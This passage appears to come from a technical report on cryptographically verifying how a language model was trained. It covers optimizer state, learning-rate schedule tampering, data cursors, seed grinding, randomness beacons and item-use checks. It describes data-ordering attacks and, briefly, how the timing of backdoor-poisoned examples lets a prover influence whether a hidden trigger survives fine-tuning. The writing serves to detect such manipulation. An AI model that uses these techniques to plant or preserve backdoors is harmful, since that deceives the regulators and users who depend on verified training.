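In Kim's experiment the reset run did better, but it also got a new learning-rate schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the moments. *MISA* (2025) trains a few parts of a model at a time. Clearing the optimizer state at each switch gave lower pre-training perplexity than preserving it, but made no significant difference in fine-tuning. The paper's explanation, that early pre-training depends little on gradient history, is only a guess. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes a network that grows from three layers to six and then nine, with fresh moments at each stage so that statistics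 from the shallower network don't bias the deeper one.

In a second experiment, which is closer to a substitution, Kim rescaled pairs of weight matrices without changing the model's predictions, then continued training with either correctly converted moments or the old ones. The old values of m were wrong by a factor of up to about nine in the deepest layer. Across seven seeds, the final perplexities differed by an average of 0.002. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gave small networks the moments of a different training run. The main effect under study, which concerned the weights, was still present.

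These results don't put a limit on what a dishonest prover can do. An accidental error in the moments is undirected, and later gradients correct much of it, whereas a dishonest prover picks the values for their effect on the weights. The results do suggest that a verifier who looks only at final loss would probably miss a modest substitution.

### What other optimizers store

Optimizers differ in how much state they keep and in what a prover could do with it. The table uses a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million weights.

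| Optimizer | State for the matrix | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | One running sum of gradients per weight | 16.8 million |
| AdamW | m and v for each weight, plus the step count | 33.6 million |
| Adafactor, without momentum | Average squared gradient for each row and column, plus the step count | 8,192 |
| Muon | One momentum value per weight | 16.8 million |

SGD with momentum adds each gradient to μ times the stored sum, then subtracts η times the result from the weight. With μ = 0.9, a planted sum m shifts the weight by an extra −9ηm in total. This shift is proportional to m because SGD does not divide by √v. Clipping is more useful here because it limits the length of an honestly computed momentum vector, and a proof could enforce that limit.

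Adafactor saves memory by estimating each weight's v from its row and column averages. In the version without momentum, every update has the opposite sign to the current gradient, so a prover who substitutes false averages can't choose which way a weight moves. They could still slow down or nearly freeze selected rows and columns. The original version changes its averaging rate with the step number, so its updates also depend on the step count.

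Muon, which several recent language models use, transforms the momentum matrix so that its overall scale doesn't affect the size of the update. A planted matrix therefore can't cause one huge step, but it can control the direction of many normal-sized ones. With a decay factor of 0.95, a planted matrix a million times larger than usual would dominate the new gradients for about 270 steps. Programs that use Muon generally use AdamW for embeddings and other parameters that aren't hidden-layer matrices, so the commitment at a segment boundary has to cover both kinds of state.

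## The learning-rate schedule and the step counter

Even when two segments agree on the weights and the optimizer state, the prover may still be able to scale every update by changing the learning rate. The learning rate needs no separate commitment, but only if the proof fixes every input to the schedule.

### Common schedules

Write t for the global step, counted from the start of the whole run, and η_max for the peak rate. Large runs usually begin with a warm-up of W steps, during which the rate rises in a straight line:

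η(t) = η_max · t/W

For years the standard continuation was cosine decay, a smooth fall along half a cosine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula as

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W)))

where T is the planned total number of steps. This makes the rate at step 60,000 depend on when the developer intends to stop. With a floor of 10% of the peak and a negligible warm-up, it is 0.41 of the peak if T is 100,000 and 0.69 if T is 150,000.

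A warm-up–stable–decay (WSD) schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Ma and Chen (2026), in *WSqD*, put the usual decay at the last 10–20% of the steps. If the decay is linear and takes up the last fraction α of the run, the rate during it is

η(t) = η_max · (T − t)/(αT)

Before the decay begins, the rate doesn't depend on T, so the developer can decide later when to stop. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes WSD's adoption in mainstream large runs to this flexibility. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a WSD schedule with a warm-up over 200 billion tokens and a decay over the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion.

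Some developers lower the learning rate slowly from the start, on a schedule that doesn't depend on when training will end. *Thomson* (2026) uses a rate proportional to 1/√t so that training can continue without a new schedule, then decays it linearly over the last 20% of training. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) replaces the schedule with averaging, so the running average becomes part of the training state.

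### What the specification has to fix

The specification has to give the schedule's exact function and all its parameters, not just its type. For example, the decay in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* follows one minus a square root instead of a straight line. For a decay to zero, that shape puts the rate at 0.29 of the peak halfway through, whereas a linear decay puts it at 0.5.

The committed schedule also has to give the planned length, T, which can differ from the actual length. *dIon* (2026) reports a cosine-scheduled run that was planned for 300 epochs but stopped after 284. A checker who calculated T from the 284 epochs would compute the wrong rate at every step after warm-up. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the number of steps in the configuration files for the main runs was only an upper bound. Using an upper bound is harmless while the rate is constant, but with a cosine schedule it would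 have changed the rate at nearly every step.

The global step, which is separate from Adam's own step count, has to carry over from one segment to the next. Each proof can take its first and last step numbers as public inputs, and the verifier can check that each segment continues from the one before. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hash the step number into every link of their chain and make T and the schedule part of the public statement. Akgül and colleagues put the schedule in a hashed manifest that a notary can record before training starts. Their step digest only records the learning rate, so the proof still has to compute the correct rate from the schedule and the step number and compare it with the recorded one.

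If the schedule counts tokens, as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the proof also needs the batch size at every step. The LLM-jp-4 developers trained their 8-billion-weight model for 3,000,000 steps with 512 sequences per batch, then for 500,000 steps with 2,048, so each later step used four times as many tokens.

Batch size and weight decay need fixed schedules for another reason, which is that they can partly substitute for the learning rate. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, combine the three in one quantity,

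τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size, λ the weight decay and D the total amount of data, with B and D in the same units. They trained models with 610 million weights while varying B, η or λ. When τ matched, the finished models retained early and late data in much the same pattern. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared rising and falling learning rates, with the overall size of the weights adjusted to compensate, and the loss curves closely matched. A prover who can't touch the rate but can choose the weight decay therefore still has a good deal of control.

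When a rule adjusts the learning rate in response to the loss, no formula in t gives the current rate, so the rate and any smoothed losses become part of the training state. *Dynamic Learning Rate Scheduling based on Loss Changes Leads to Faster Convergence* (2025) presents a rule that scales the rate by a factor according to changes in the loss, with optional smoothing. A 2-billion-weight model diverged with a factor of 0.25 but reached similar final losses with factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would handle such state-dependent rules through a declared deterministic update, and their proof certifies only what the developer declares.

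The schedule in *Replay on Demand* (2026) is harder to prove because its decay starts when the validation loss of a separate comparison run converges. A proof of the main run can't establish that this condition was met, so the developer would have to either commit to the comparison run too or record the starting step as a decision.

### A cosine restart in the last third

Suppose the specification declares cosine decay from the peak to 10% of it, the run has three equal segments, and the warm-up is negligible. The mean rate over the last third, as a fraction of the peak, is

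0.1 + 0.45 × (1 − (3/π) · sin(2π/3)) = 0.178

If the proof checks only that each rate is between 10% and 100% of the peak, the prover can run a complete new cosine cycle inside the last segment. The mean rate in that segment is then 55% of the peak, about three times the declared mean. Every rate is in the permitted range, the final rate is the expected 10%, and the weights and moments match at the boundary.

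Checking the formula doesn't help if the prover supplies t privately. The prover can claim that the last segment starts at step 0 and so use the rates of the first third, whose mean is 0.92.

Without weight decay, the weight of each update in the final model is proportional to its learning rate, so the restart gives the segment's data about three times the influence. Weight decay reduces the ratio because it also shrinks the contribution of earlier steps. Bergsma and colleagues treat the final AdamW weights as a weighted average of all the updates, in which update i has the coefficient

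cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ)

The sum of these coefficients over the last third is that third's share of the final weights. The table applies the formula at two values of τ, using the peak learning rate for η in τ. In the experiments, τ was about 0.3 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, and about 0.1 in one set of runs with 610 million weights.

| Schedule in the last third | Mean rate (fraction of peak) | Share of final weights, τ = 0.3 | Share of final weights, τ = 0.1 |
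|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 0.18 | 18% | 45% |
| New cosine cycle | 0.55 | 46% | 84% |
| Step counter set back to 0 | 0.92 | 64% | 95% |

In a very long run, the last third may supply nearly all of the average under any of these schedules. For example, the first-phase settings of the dense LLM-jp-4 model give a τ of about 0.01. A restart would then mostly change which part of the last third contributes to the average. The coefficients only approximate what the model retains, since Bergsma and colleagues found that early updates lose more of their effect than the formula implies.

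Several experiments suggest that this kind of reweighting matters in practice. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) switched models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights from training on general web text to training on a knowledge-focused dataset. The resulting shift in loss depended on the sum of the learning rates, not just on the number of steps. By that measure, the restart is like training on the segment's data for three times as long at the declared mean rate.

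*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs on models with 630 million and 3 billion weights. When the learning rate fell throughout continued training, mixing in mathematical text early gave a lower final loss on that text than saving it for the end. The reverse held with a constant rate and the same data schedules. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) also attributes the weak results of putting the best data last to low learning rates late in training. Designing the data order and the learning rate together improved average benchmark scores by 1.64% over random order for 1.5-billion-weight models trained on 30 billion tokens.

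A prover could exploit this by raising the learning rate on a favoured part of the committed data or by running some required data at the lowest permitted rate. Such a change might not show in the final loss, since *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three honest schedules that ended at essentially the same validation loss.

### Re-warming a finished run

Developers also restart schedules for ordinary reasons. By the end of a cosine schedule, the learning rate is so low that training progresses slowly. Developers who want to continue often raise it again, which is called re-warming.

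Early results on re-warming the learning rate were discouraging. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) found that it worsened the loss even when the data stayed the same, and that the models didn't appear to recover. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) started from a checkpoint trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. Re-warming to 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the validation loss on the Pile by up to 0.1 when training continued on the Pile, and by 0.35 when it switched to SlimPajama, another collection.

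*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) tested extending training from 8 trillion to 8.3 trillion tokens on a model that has 15 billion weights, according to Ma and Chen. Every schedule with a warm-up lowered accuracy, and decaying directly from the old minimum rate worked best. The length of the warm-up seems to matter less. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) predicts that it has little effect on the final loss, which is consistent with earlier measurements.

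Newer work gives a more mixed picture. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) trained a 570-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens of web text and then 100 billion of code. It compared a re-warmed cosine schedule with one that resumes from a constant rate:

| Second stage | Re-warmed cosine: average benchmark accuracy | Best schedule without re-warming: average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 38.58% | 40.09% |
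| Half code, half earlier web text | 46.37% | 46.81% |

Avoiding re-warming helped most when the new data differed sharply from the old and the developer mixed in none of the old data. German was an exception. After a third stage on German text, the averages on German benchmarks were nearly equal, at 28.09% and 28.10%.

Wang and colleagues found that a higher re-warmed peak learning rate lowered the loss on the new data but raised it on the old, and that checkpoints whose rate had decayed less adapted better. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that higher rates caused larger loss spikes at the start of fine-tuning but led to lower final losses.

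These differences justify recording a restart even when nobody is cheating. It's also useful to record whether a starting checkpoint came before or after a decay. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning if they had been pre-trained without decay.

### Recording a change as a dated amendment

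Developers often change schedules partway through a run, so forbidding all changes to the specification would be impractical. A developer can instead publish a dated amendment that states the hash of the old specification, the step and committed state at which the change takes effect, and the new rule. The old rule still applies to earlier steps. Each segment proof uses the rule in force at each of its steps, and the verifier checks that all the proofs refer to the same specification and list of amendments. Without this check, the prover could cite a different edited copy in each proof and so use a different T in every segment.

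Three common changes need somewhat different entries:

- **Extending a run.** If the developer changes T from 100,000 to 150,000 at step 60,000 of a cosine run, the rate jumps from 0.41 to 0.69 of the peak, so the amendment should say whether it jumps or rises gradually. With WSD, Ma and Chen describe discarding the final decay and resuming from the last step before it. They also note that the best peak rate falls as runs get longer, so the developer may want to amend the peak as well.
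- **Lowering the rate.** *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a run that held its rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps after warm-up, until the developers cut it to 0.0005 because improvement was slowing. The developers in *K2-V2* (2025) ended pre-training at a non-zero rate after the size of the weights stopped changing below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. A cut after instability needs the same kind of entry, plus a record of any rollback.
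- **Starting a decay from a stable checkpoint.** The LLM-jp-4 developers copied the state of their 8-billion-weight run at several points and decayed only the copies, while the main run continued at a constant rate. Their first-phase branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. The proof for a released model has to follow the main run to the right fork and then the branch.

As amendments, the examples might read:

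| Change | Takes effect | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine extension | Step 60,000 | Rise over 1,000 steps to the cosine curve with T = 150,000, then follow it |
| Cut in *MiniLingua* | Step 46,000 | Constant rate of 0.0005 |
| Last first-phase branch in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Copy of the main run at step 2,900,000 | Decay to zero over 100,000 steps, following one minus a square root |

The date is useful only if someone other than the developer vouches for it. In one variant of their audit, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require a signed or timestamped certificate that freezes a stretch of training before the auditor reveals which steps to check. The same order would work here, with the developer freezing the state at the boundary, publishing the amendment, and then training under it.

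Even then, the timestamp shows only that the amendment existed by a certain time. The developer might have tried five continuations in private and published the amendment that fits the best one. Network taps like those Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose could reveal extra steps on a monitored cluster, but not on machines elsewhere.

A verifier can only partly check a developer's stated reason for cutting the learning rate. If the developer has committed to the validation losses and proved them correct, the verifier can confirm that improvement was slowing before the cut, but not that the slowdown was the developer's motive.

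Sometimes an amendment's date does show that the developer had already seen results. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each stable phase and decayed the learning rate from there for about 20% as many steps as the stable phase. There's nothing wrong with that procedure, but an amendment naming the chosen checkpoint could only be written after the losses were known. Writing the selection rule into the original specification would remove the developer's discretion, but the proof would then have to cover the validation losses as well as the training steps.

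## Data order and the position in the data

A prover who can choose the batches can influence the model while obeying the declared update rule and learning-rate schedule. Committing to the dataset doesn't prevent this, because it fixes which examples exist but not when the run uses them. The specification also needs a rule for the order, and each segment boundary needs a data cursor, which records the run's exact position in that order.

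### How a training program picks the next batch

With a small dataset, the program numbers the examples, uses a seed to generate a random permutation of the numbers, and takes them in batches. For the next epoch it generates a new permutation, often from the seed plus the epoch number.

Programs often read very large text datasets as a stream instead, which takes more machinery:

1. The dataset consists of many files, called shards. The program shuffles the list of shards and deals them out to worker processes that load data in parallel. Hugging Face's *Stream*, the documentation of a widely used data library, has an example with 64 shards and 4 workers, so each worker gets 16.
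2. Reading a shard from start to finish would leave neighbouring examples together. The loader therefore keeps a shuffle buffer, by default 1,000 examples in the Hugging Face library. It draws one at random and fills the gap with the next example from the shard.
3. If the data come from several sources, the loader picks a source at random before each example, according to mixture weights such as 80% English and 20% French. It also needs a rule for when a source runs out. The Hugging Face library stops there by default, but it can also start that source again.
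4. Documents vary in length, while the model takes sequences of a fixed number of tokens. Many programs join documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, which is called packing. A cut usually falls inside a document, and the remainder goes into the next sequence.

Workers also load batches ahead of time so that the graphics processors are not left idle. The loader has therefore usually read further into the data than the model has trained.

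### What a data cursor must hold

The cursor has to settle every choice in this process that the specification doesn't already settle:

| Part of the cursor | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Epoch number | The program may reuse an old permutation |
| Number of examples the model has trained on in this epoch | The next segment can start anywhere in the order |
| Each worker's shards and its position in them | Workers can repeat or skip parts of a shard |
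| Contents of the shuffle buffer, and the state of its random generator | Examples in the buffer can disappear or come out in another order |
| Unused end of the last packed document | All later sequences start at different tokens |
| Position in each source, and the state of the generator that picks sources | The mixture can change |

Current loaders save some of this. By default, PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* saves the number of batches it has delivered and runs through that many again when it resumes. If the dataset or the sampler (the component that chooses the indices) can save its own state, the loader saves that too. It gathers state from all its worker processes but not across ranks, which are separate training processes that usually control one graphics processor each. A run on 1,000 graphics processors could therefore have 1,000 loader states, and the boundary has to cover all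 of them.

The loader in the Kempner Institute's *Stateful dataloader* documentation saves the epoch, the number of batches delivered and the sampler's state. Even if all three are restored, changing the number of workers gives the workers different seeds, so later shuffling differs. The code finds its position by multiplying the saved number of batches by the current batch size, so a run that stopped after 100 batches of 512 and resumed with batches of 2,048 would skip 204,800 samples instead of 51,200. MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataloader* counts samples instead of batches, which avoids this problem.

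The Kempner Institute's default training script doesn't save the data loader's state. After a restart, the run goes back to the first batch of the current epoch and repeats the batches it had already trained on. According to the Kempner Institute, the loss curve is otherwise indistinguishable from an uninterrupted run's. So honest developers can repeat data without noticing, and a verifier who looks only at the loss won't notice either.

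### An example with twelve items

Suppose a dataset has twelve items, the batch size is three, and the seed gives the order 7, 2, 11, 4, 9, 1, 12, 5, 8, 3, 10, 6. The boundary after the second batch records the weights, the full optimizer state, the step number and the hash of the dataset, but no data cursor.

| Step | Declared batch | Batch the prover uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 2, 11 | 7, 2, 11 |
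| 2 | 4, 9, 1 | 4, 9, 1 |
| 3 | 12, 5, 8 | 4, 9, 1 |
| 4 | 3, 10, 6 | 3, 10, 6 |

Each segment proof shows that every item used belongs to the committed dataset and that the updates are correct. Both proofs are valid, even though the model trained on items 4, 9 and 1 twice and skipped items 12, 5 and 8. If a regulator had required those last three as safety examples, the developer could point to their presence in the dataset even though the model never trained on them.

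If the proofs check only that items belong to the dataset, the prover can choose any of 220 batches at each step, which gives about 2.3 billion possible runs of four steps. If the position "epoch 1, six items used" is recorded at the boundary, and each proof computes its batches from the seed and that position, only the declared run is possible.

With a shuffle buffer, the count alone doesn't determine which items are in the buffer. Suppose the loader reads the items in numerical order through a buffer of four. After six draws it has read items 1 to 10, and four of them are still in the buffer. Item 10 must be one of them because it has just arrived, but the other three can be any of items 1 to 9, which makes 84 possible buffers with the same count. The seed determines which one is right, but a proof that relied on this would have to repeat all the earlier draws. It is simpler to commit to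 the buffer's contents and the random number generator's state at the segment boundary.

### Why order matters even with clean data

Suppose a program takes one step of plain gradient descent on source A and one on source B. The second gradient depends on where the first step left the weights, so swapping the sources changes the result. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the difference to leading order:

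θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here g is a source's gradient and H is its Hessian, the matrix describing how the gradient changes with the weights. For one pair of steps the difference is tiny, because it scales with η² and the learning rate η is small. But an epoch of N steps has about N²/2 pairs, and an attacker can try to make their effects add up instead of cancelling.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to show that this can work. The attacker controls only the order in which data reach the model. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data through unchanged and trains a small stand-in model on them, then orders the data by the stand-in's losses in later epochs. The table gives test accuracy with batches of 32, as a range over four orderings.

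| Task | Normal order | Whole batches reordered | Items regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews headlines, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column overstates how well the attacked models did, because their best results came in the first epoch, before the attack began. In later epochs, the image models did little better than guessing. A model whose batches were reordered only in epoch 10 was still 3 points behind at epoch 100.

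Reordering whole batches was a much weaker attack than regrouping items. It barely affected the text classifier, and it lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points on any task when the attacker had to work with newly sampled batches each epoch. Regrouping still worked under that condition, and one ordering left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 35%.

Shumailov and colleagues also trained a model to assign a chosen class to images carrying a certain pattern, though they trained it only on natural images. This worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could see the model and at best 68% when the attacker couldn't, with large variation between target classes. Openly tampering with the training images worked on over 99%. However, the natural-image attack used some items repeatedly and left others out, so it didn't rely on order alone. A proof that the run used every item exactly once would rule out this version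 of the attack.

Later work on small networks gives mixed evidence on how strong these effects are. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, placed up to 100 specially chosen digits at the start of a 60,000-image dataset. With 100 chosen digits, accuracy after five epochs was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. They ran each condition once, and accuracy was lower with 20 chosen digits than with 50, so some of the difference is probably noise.

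*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a far larger effect on an arithmetic task, with the same examples in every condition. Two fixed orders, each repeated in every epoch, led to 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs. One of them was a random permutation. Another fixed order prevented learning, and reshuffling before each epoch gave 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 epochs. Whether a program reshuffles between epochs can therefore decide the outcome, at least on a task like this, so the specification has to include that choice.

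### Does the effect hold for language models?

Data order affects language models, but nobody seems to have published an attack that seriously damages or steers a large one by reordering clean data.

The most direct evidence that data order leaves a trace comes from Sweeney, who trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on pairs of sources in both orders. After one small step on each source, a calculation on the two sets of weights identified which model came from which order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace faded with further training. These experiments mostly used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, according to Sweeney, the difference between the two sets of weights is proportional to the learning rate η instead of η², because the optimizer state advances with each step. The difference could therefore be considerably larger in ordinary runs.

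In full pre-training, random reordering seems to change little on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated training for five sizes of language model, for a total of ten seeds each, and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions. Deliberate orders have somewhat more effect. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that a model trained on data in easy-to-hard order did better than one trained on the same data shuffled. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three easy-to-hard curricula and found differences in training stability that narrowed in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source appeared, so these runs can't separate the effect of difficulty order from that of source order.

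Fine-tuning on little data is more sensitive to data order. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) trained on ten subsets of data, each in ten different orders, and shuffling alone made translation quality vary widely. The timing of malicious data also matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on data containing a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Continued training on clean data brought the attack's success rate close to zero, so a prover who can decide when the poisoned examples appear can influence whether the backdoor survives.

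The main reason to fix the data order in a language-model run is therefore that a prover could otherwise repeat data, skip it or train on it at a bad time, all without a clever attack. Subtle ordering attacks are another reason, but a weaker one on present evidence.

### Who picks the seed

Even if the specification derives the data order from a seed, the prover can try many seeds and keep the one that gives the outcome it prefers. This is called seed grinding, and every proof for the chosen run would still be valid.

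Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the seed from the data themselves:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ s_rand)

where d₁ to dₐ are the items and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one item gives an unrelated order, so a prover can't design the items around the order in which the model will meet them. Nor can the prover easily construct a second dataset that would explain the same finished model. The verifier checks the order by testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data from the segment before it. This test only shows whether an item was in the right segment, not where in the segment it came.

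Choi and colleagues include the seed s_rand so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. It can take about 4.3 billion values, which removes all protection for the twelve-item dataset. Twelve items have 479 million orders, so an average of nine seeds produce any order the prover wants. With 1,000 documents, about four seeds would put three chosen documents at the end in a chosen sequence. With a billion documents, a prover could probably find a seed that puts four chosen documents in the last 1% of training, but would struggle to do it with six. None of these searches requires training.

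Searching for a seed by its effect on the finished model normally requires a training run per seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues tried this with logistic regression on five datasets in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. Between 1.5% and 13.5% of test cases changed class under at least one of 1,000 other seeds, counting only cases where the reference model's probability was outside 0.45 to 0.55. A prover could choose a seed that flips any one of those cases, but not all of them with the same seed.

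Testing 1,000 data orders is impractical if each test requires pre-training a large model, but feasible if each is a short fine-tuning run. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to predict the effect of an order without retraining, and such methods might further reduce the compute needed to search over orders.

Tan and colleagues also object to deriving the seed from a hash. If the prover hashes a commitment to the data, they can vary the commitment's hiding randomness until they get a seed they want. If the prover hashes the data directly, the proof has to show that the hashed data match the commitment, which adds a lot of computation. Even with that proof, the prover could get a new seed by adding a blank line to one document. Tan and colleagues instead ignore the training process and prove that the model is close to the mathematical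 optimum. This works for problems with a single best solution, such as regularised logistic regression, but not for ordinary language-model training.

### Beacons and jointly chosen seeds

A better remedy is to make the seed depend on something that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to the data. The developer then gains nothing by varying the data beforehand, because they can't predict the seed.

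A public randomness beacon publishes a new random value at fixed times. Nobody can predict the value, and anyone can check it later. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon called drand, which publishes a value every three seconds. Its protocol is designed to choose audit samples, but it would also work for a training seed. The data holder sends several independent servers a signed commitment that names the current beacon round. The servers accept the commitment only if it arrives before the beacon publishes the value for two rounds later, which decides the draw. This ensures that the data holder commits before knowing the value, as long as one required server is honest and too few beacon operators collude to predict it.

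A beacon doesn't stop a developer from registering many commitments and keeping the best. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns proofs about the use of finished models, gives the same warning and adds that letting the prover choose among past beacon rounds is just as bad. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for an audit that samples 10% of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The audit misses all ten 35% of the time with one commitment, and 88% of the time if the data holder can choose among five.

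They counter this by agreeing on a name for the audit in advance and having each server accept only one commitment under that name. After the draw, the verifier asks the servers directly what they registered, so the data holder can't quietly abandon a bad result. Under Karamuk and colleagues' rule, an abandoned draw counts as a failed audit. That would be harsh for training, since developers abandon runs for many honest reasons. A register of training runs would probably have to allow new attempts but keep the old ones listed. Restarts within a run create more chances to grind and need separate rules.

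The other option is for the developer and the verifier to choose the seed together:

1. The developer commits to the dataset and to a secret random number.
2. The verifier sends a random number of its own.
3. The developer reveals the secret number, and the seed is a hash of both numbers and the dataset commitment.

Neither side can steer the result alone. But the developer learns the seed first and could refuse to continue, so a refusal has to count as a used attempt.

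| | Public beacon | Jointly chosen seed |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part before training | Developer and registration servers | Developer and verifier |
| Who can rely on it later | Anyone who trusts the beacon and one server | Only those who trust that verifier |
| How a prover could still cheat | Register many commitments | Break off after seeing the seed, or collude with the verifier |

The joint method is simpler for one regulator and one developer, and it needs no outside service. A beacon is better if many customers want to check the same model because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a developer can't repeat the training with a different seed for every verifier.

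Either method has to be repeated if the data arrive in stages. Choi and colleagues suggest a new seed for each new dataset, provided that each dataset is large enough to prevent a search over orders. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour produces the data during training. A beacon value could still fix how the program samples from data it has already collected and committed to.

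### Public and hidden batch selection

Once the seed is settled, the proof must show that each batch follows from it. Akgül and colleagues offer two kinds of sampler in their fine-tuning protocol.

Anyone can use the public sampler to compute the batch's indices from the seed and the step number. The developer reveals the Merkle path for each index to show that the item belongs to the committed dataset. Each leaf is a hash of the example, its label and some descriptive data, with no added randomness, so an outsider who guesses all of these correctly can see at which step the model trained on the example.

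The private sampler keeps the indices secret, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that the items belong to the dataset. Proving membership alone allows the same repetition as in the twelve-item example. Akgül and colleagues add quotas that limit how many examples an epoch may take from each category, but these don't limit how often an individual item is used. Suppose items 1 to 6 are English, items 7 to 12 are French, and each language has a quota of six. The batches {1, 2, 7}, {1, 2, 7}, {1, 7, 8} and {1, 7, 8} meet both quotas while using only four of the twelve items.

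A private sampler can be as strict as a public one if the indices stay secret but the developer can't choose them. For example, the developer could commit to a secret key before the beacon value appears, and the proof would then compute each index from the key, the beacon value and the step number. The order stays hidden from anyone without the key, and the commitment prevents the developer from changing the key later. The one-commitment rule must also cover the key, or the developer could grind by registering many keys.

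### Showing that each item was used once

If the order is a permutation that the proof computes from the seed, the verifier can use positions to check that no item is used twice across segments. The first segment's proof covers positions 1 to 6 and the second covers positions 7 to 12. The verifier checks that the ranges meet without a gap or an overlap. Since a permutation contains every number once, no item can appear twice. This also works when the order is hidden, because the verifier can't tell from the positions which items occupy them. A document that appears twice in the dataset still counts as two items.

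Shuffle buffers and multiple workers make positions harder to use, because the order depends on the loader's internal state. One alternative is to allow each item to be used at most once. The run would then have to carry one bit per item across each boundary to show whether the item has been used. That takes 125 megabytes for a billion items, but the boundary record needs only a commitment to the bits.

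A more compact method is to keep a single running product. After the developer commits to all the batches in the epoch, the verifier picks a random number r from the proof system's finite field. Each segment multiplies the product by (r + i) for every item i it uses, and passes the result to the next segment. At the end of the epoch, the product must equal (r + 1)(r + 2)⋯(r + 12).

In the earlier example, the prover used items 4, 9 and 1 in place of 12, 5 and 8. The false product matches the correct one only if

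(r + 4)(r + 9)(r + 1) = (r + 12)(r + 5)(r + 8),

which simplifies to 11r² + 147r + 444 = 0, or if r makes one of the nine factors that both products share equal to zero. At most eleven values of r satisfy one of these conditions. In a field of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, the prover's chance of passing is below 2⁻²⁵². For a billion items it would still be below 2⁻²²⁶.

This check shows only that the epoch used the right collection of items, regardless of order. It prevents an attacker from repeating or omitting items but doesn't prevent an ordering attack, so if the order matters, the proof must also verify the loader's random choices.

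The claim also has to match what the program does. The Kempner Institute's loader drops an incomplete batch at the end of an epoch, so with thirteen items and batches of three, an honest run leaves one item out. The final product would need a factor for that item, and the loader's rule would have to determine which item it is. If a run stops partway through an epoch, the developer can commit to the list of unused items and include their factors in the same way. If the mixture rule repeats a small source, the claim shouldn't require each item from that source to be used only once. Each source then needs its own pass number and its own product, and the boundary has to include both.

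## Random generators and other state that is easy to forget

A training step usually makes random choices even after its batch is fixed, and it often reads stored values other than weights and optimizer state. If the commitment at a segment boundary omits any of these, the prover can supply it privately. Some of them give the prover about as much control over the finished model as freely chosen optimizer moments do.

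### Stateful and counter-based generators

A stateful generator updates its internal state at every draw, sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ), so each number depends on the draws before it. The numerical library NumPy keeps one such state for the whole program. JAX's guide *Pseudorandom numbers* describes this state as 624 32-bit integers plus a position. One extra draw anywhere in the program changes every later number.

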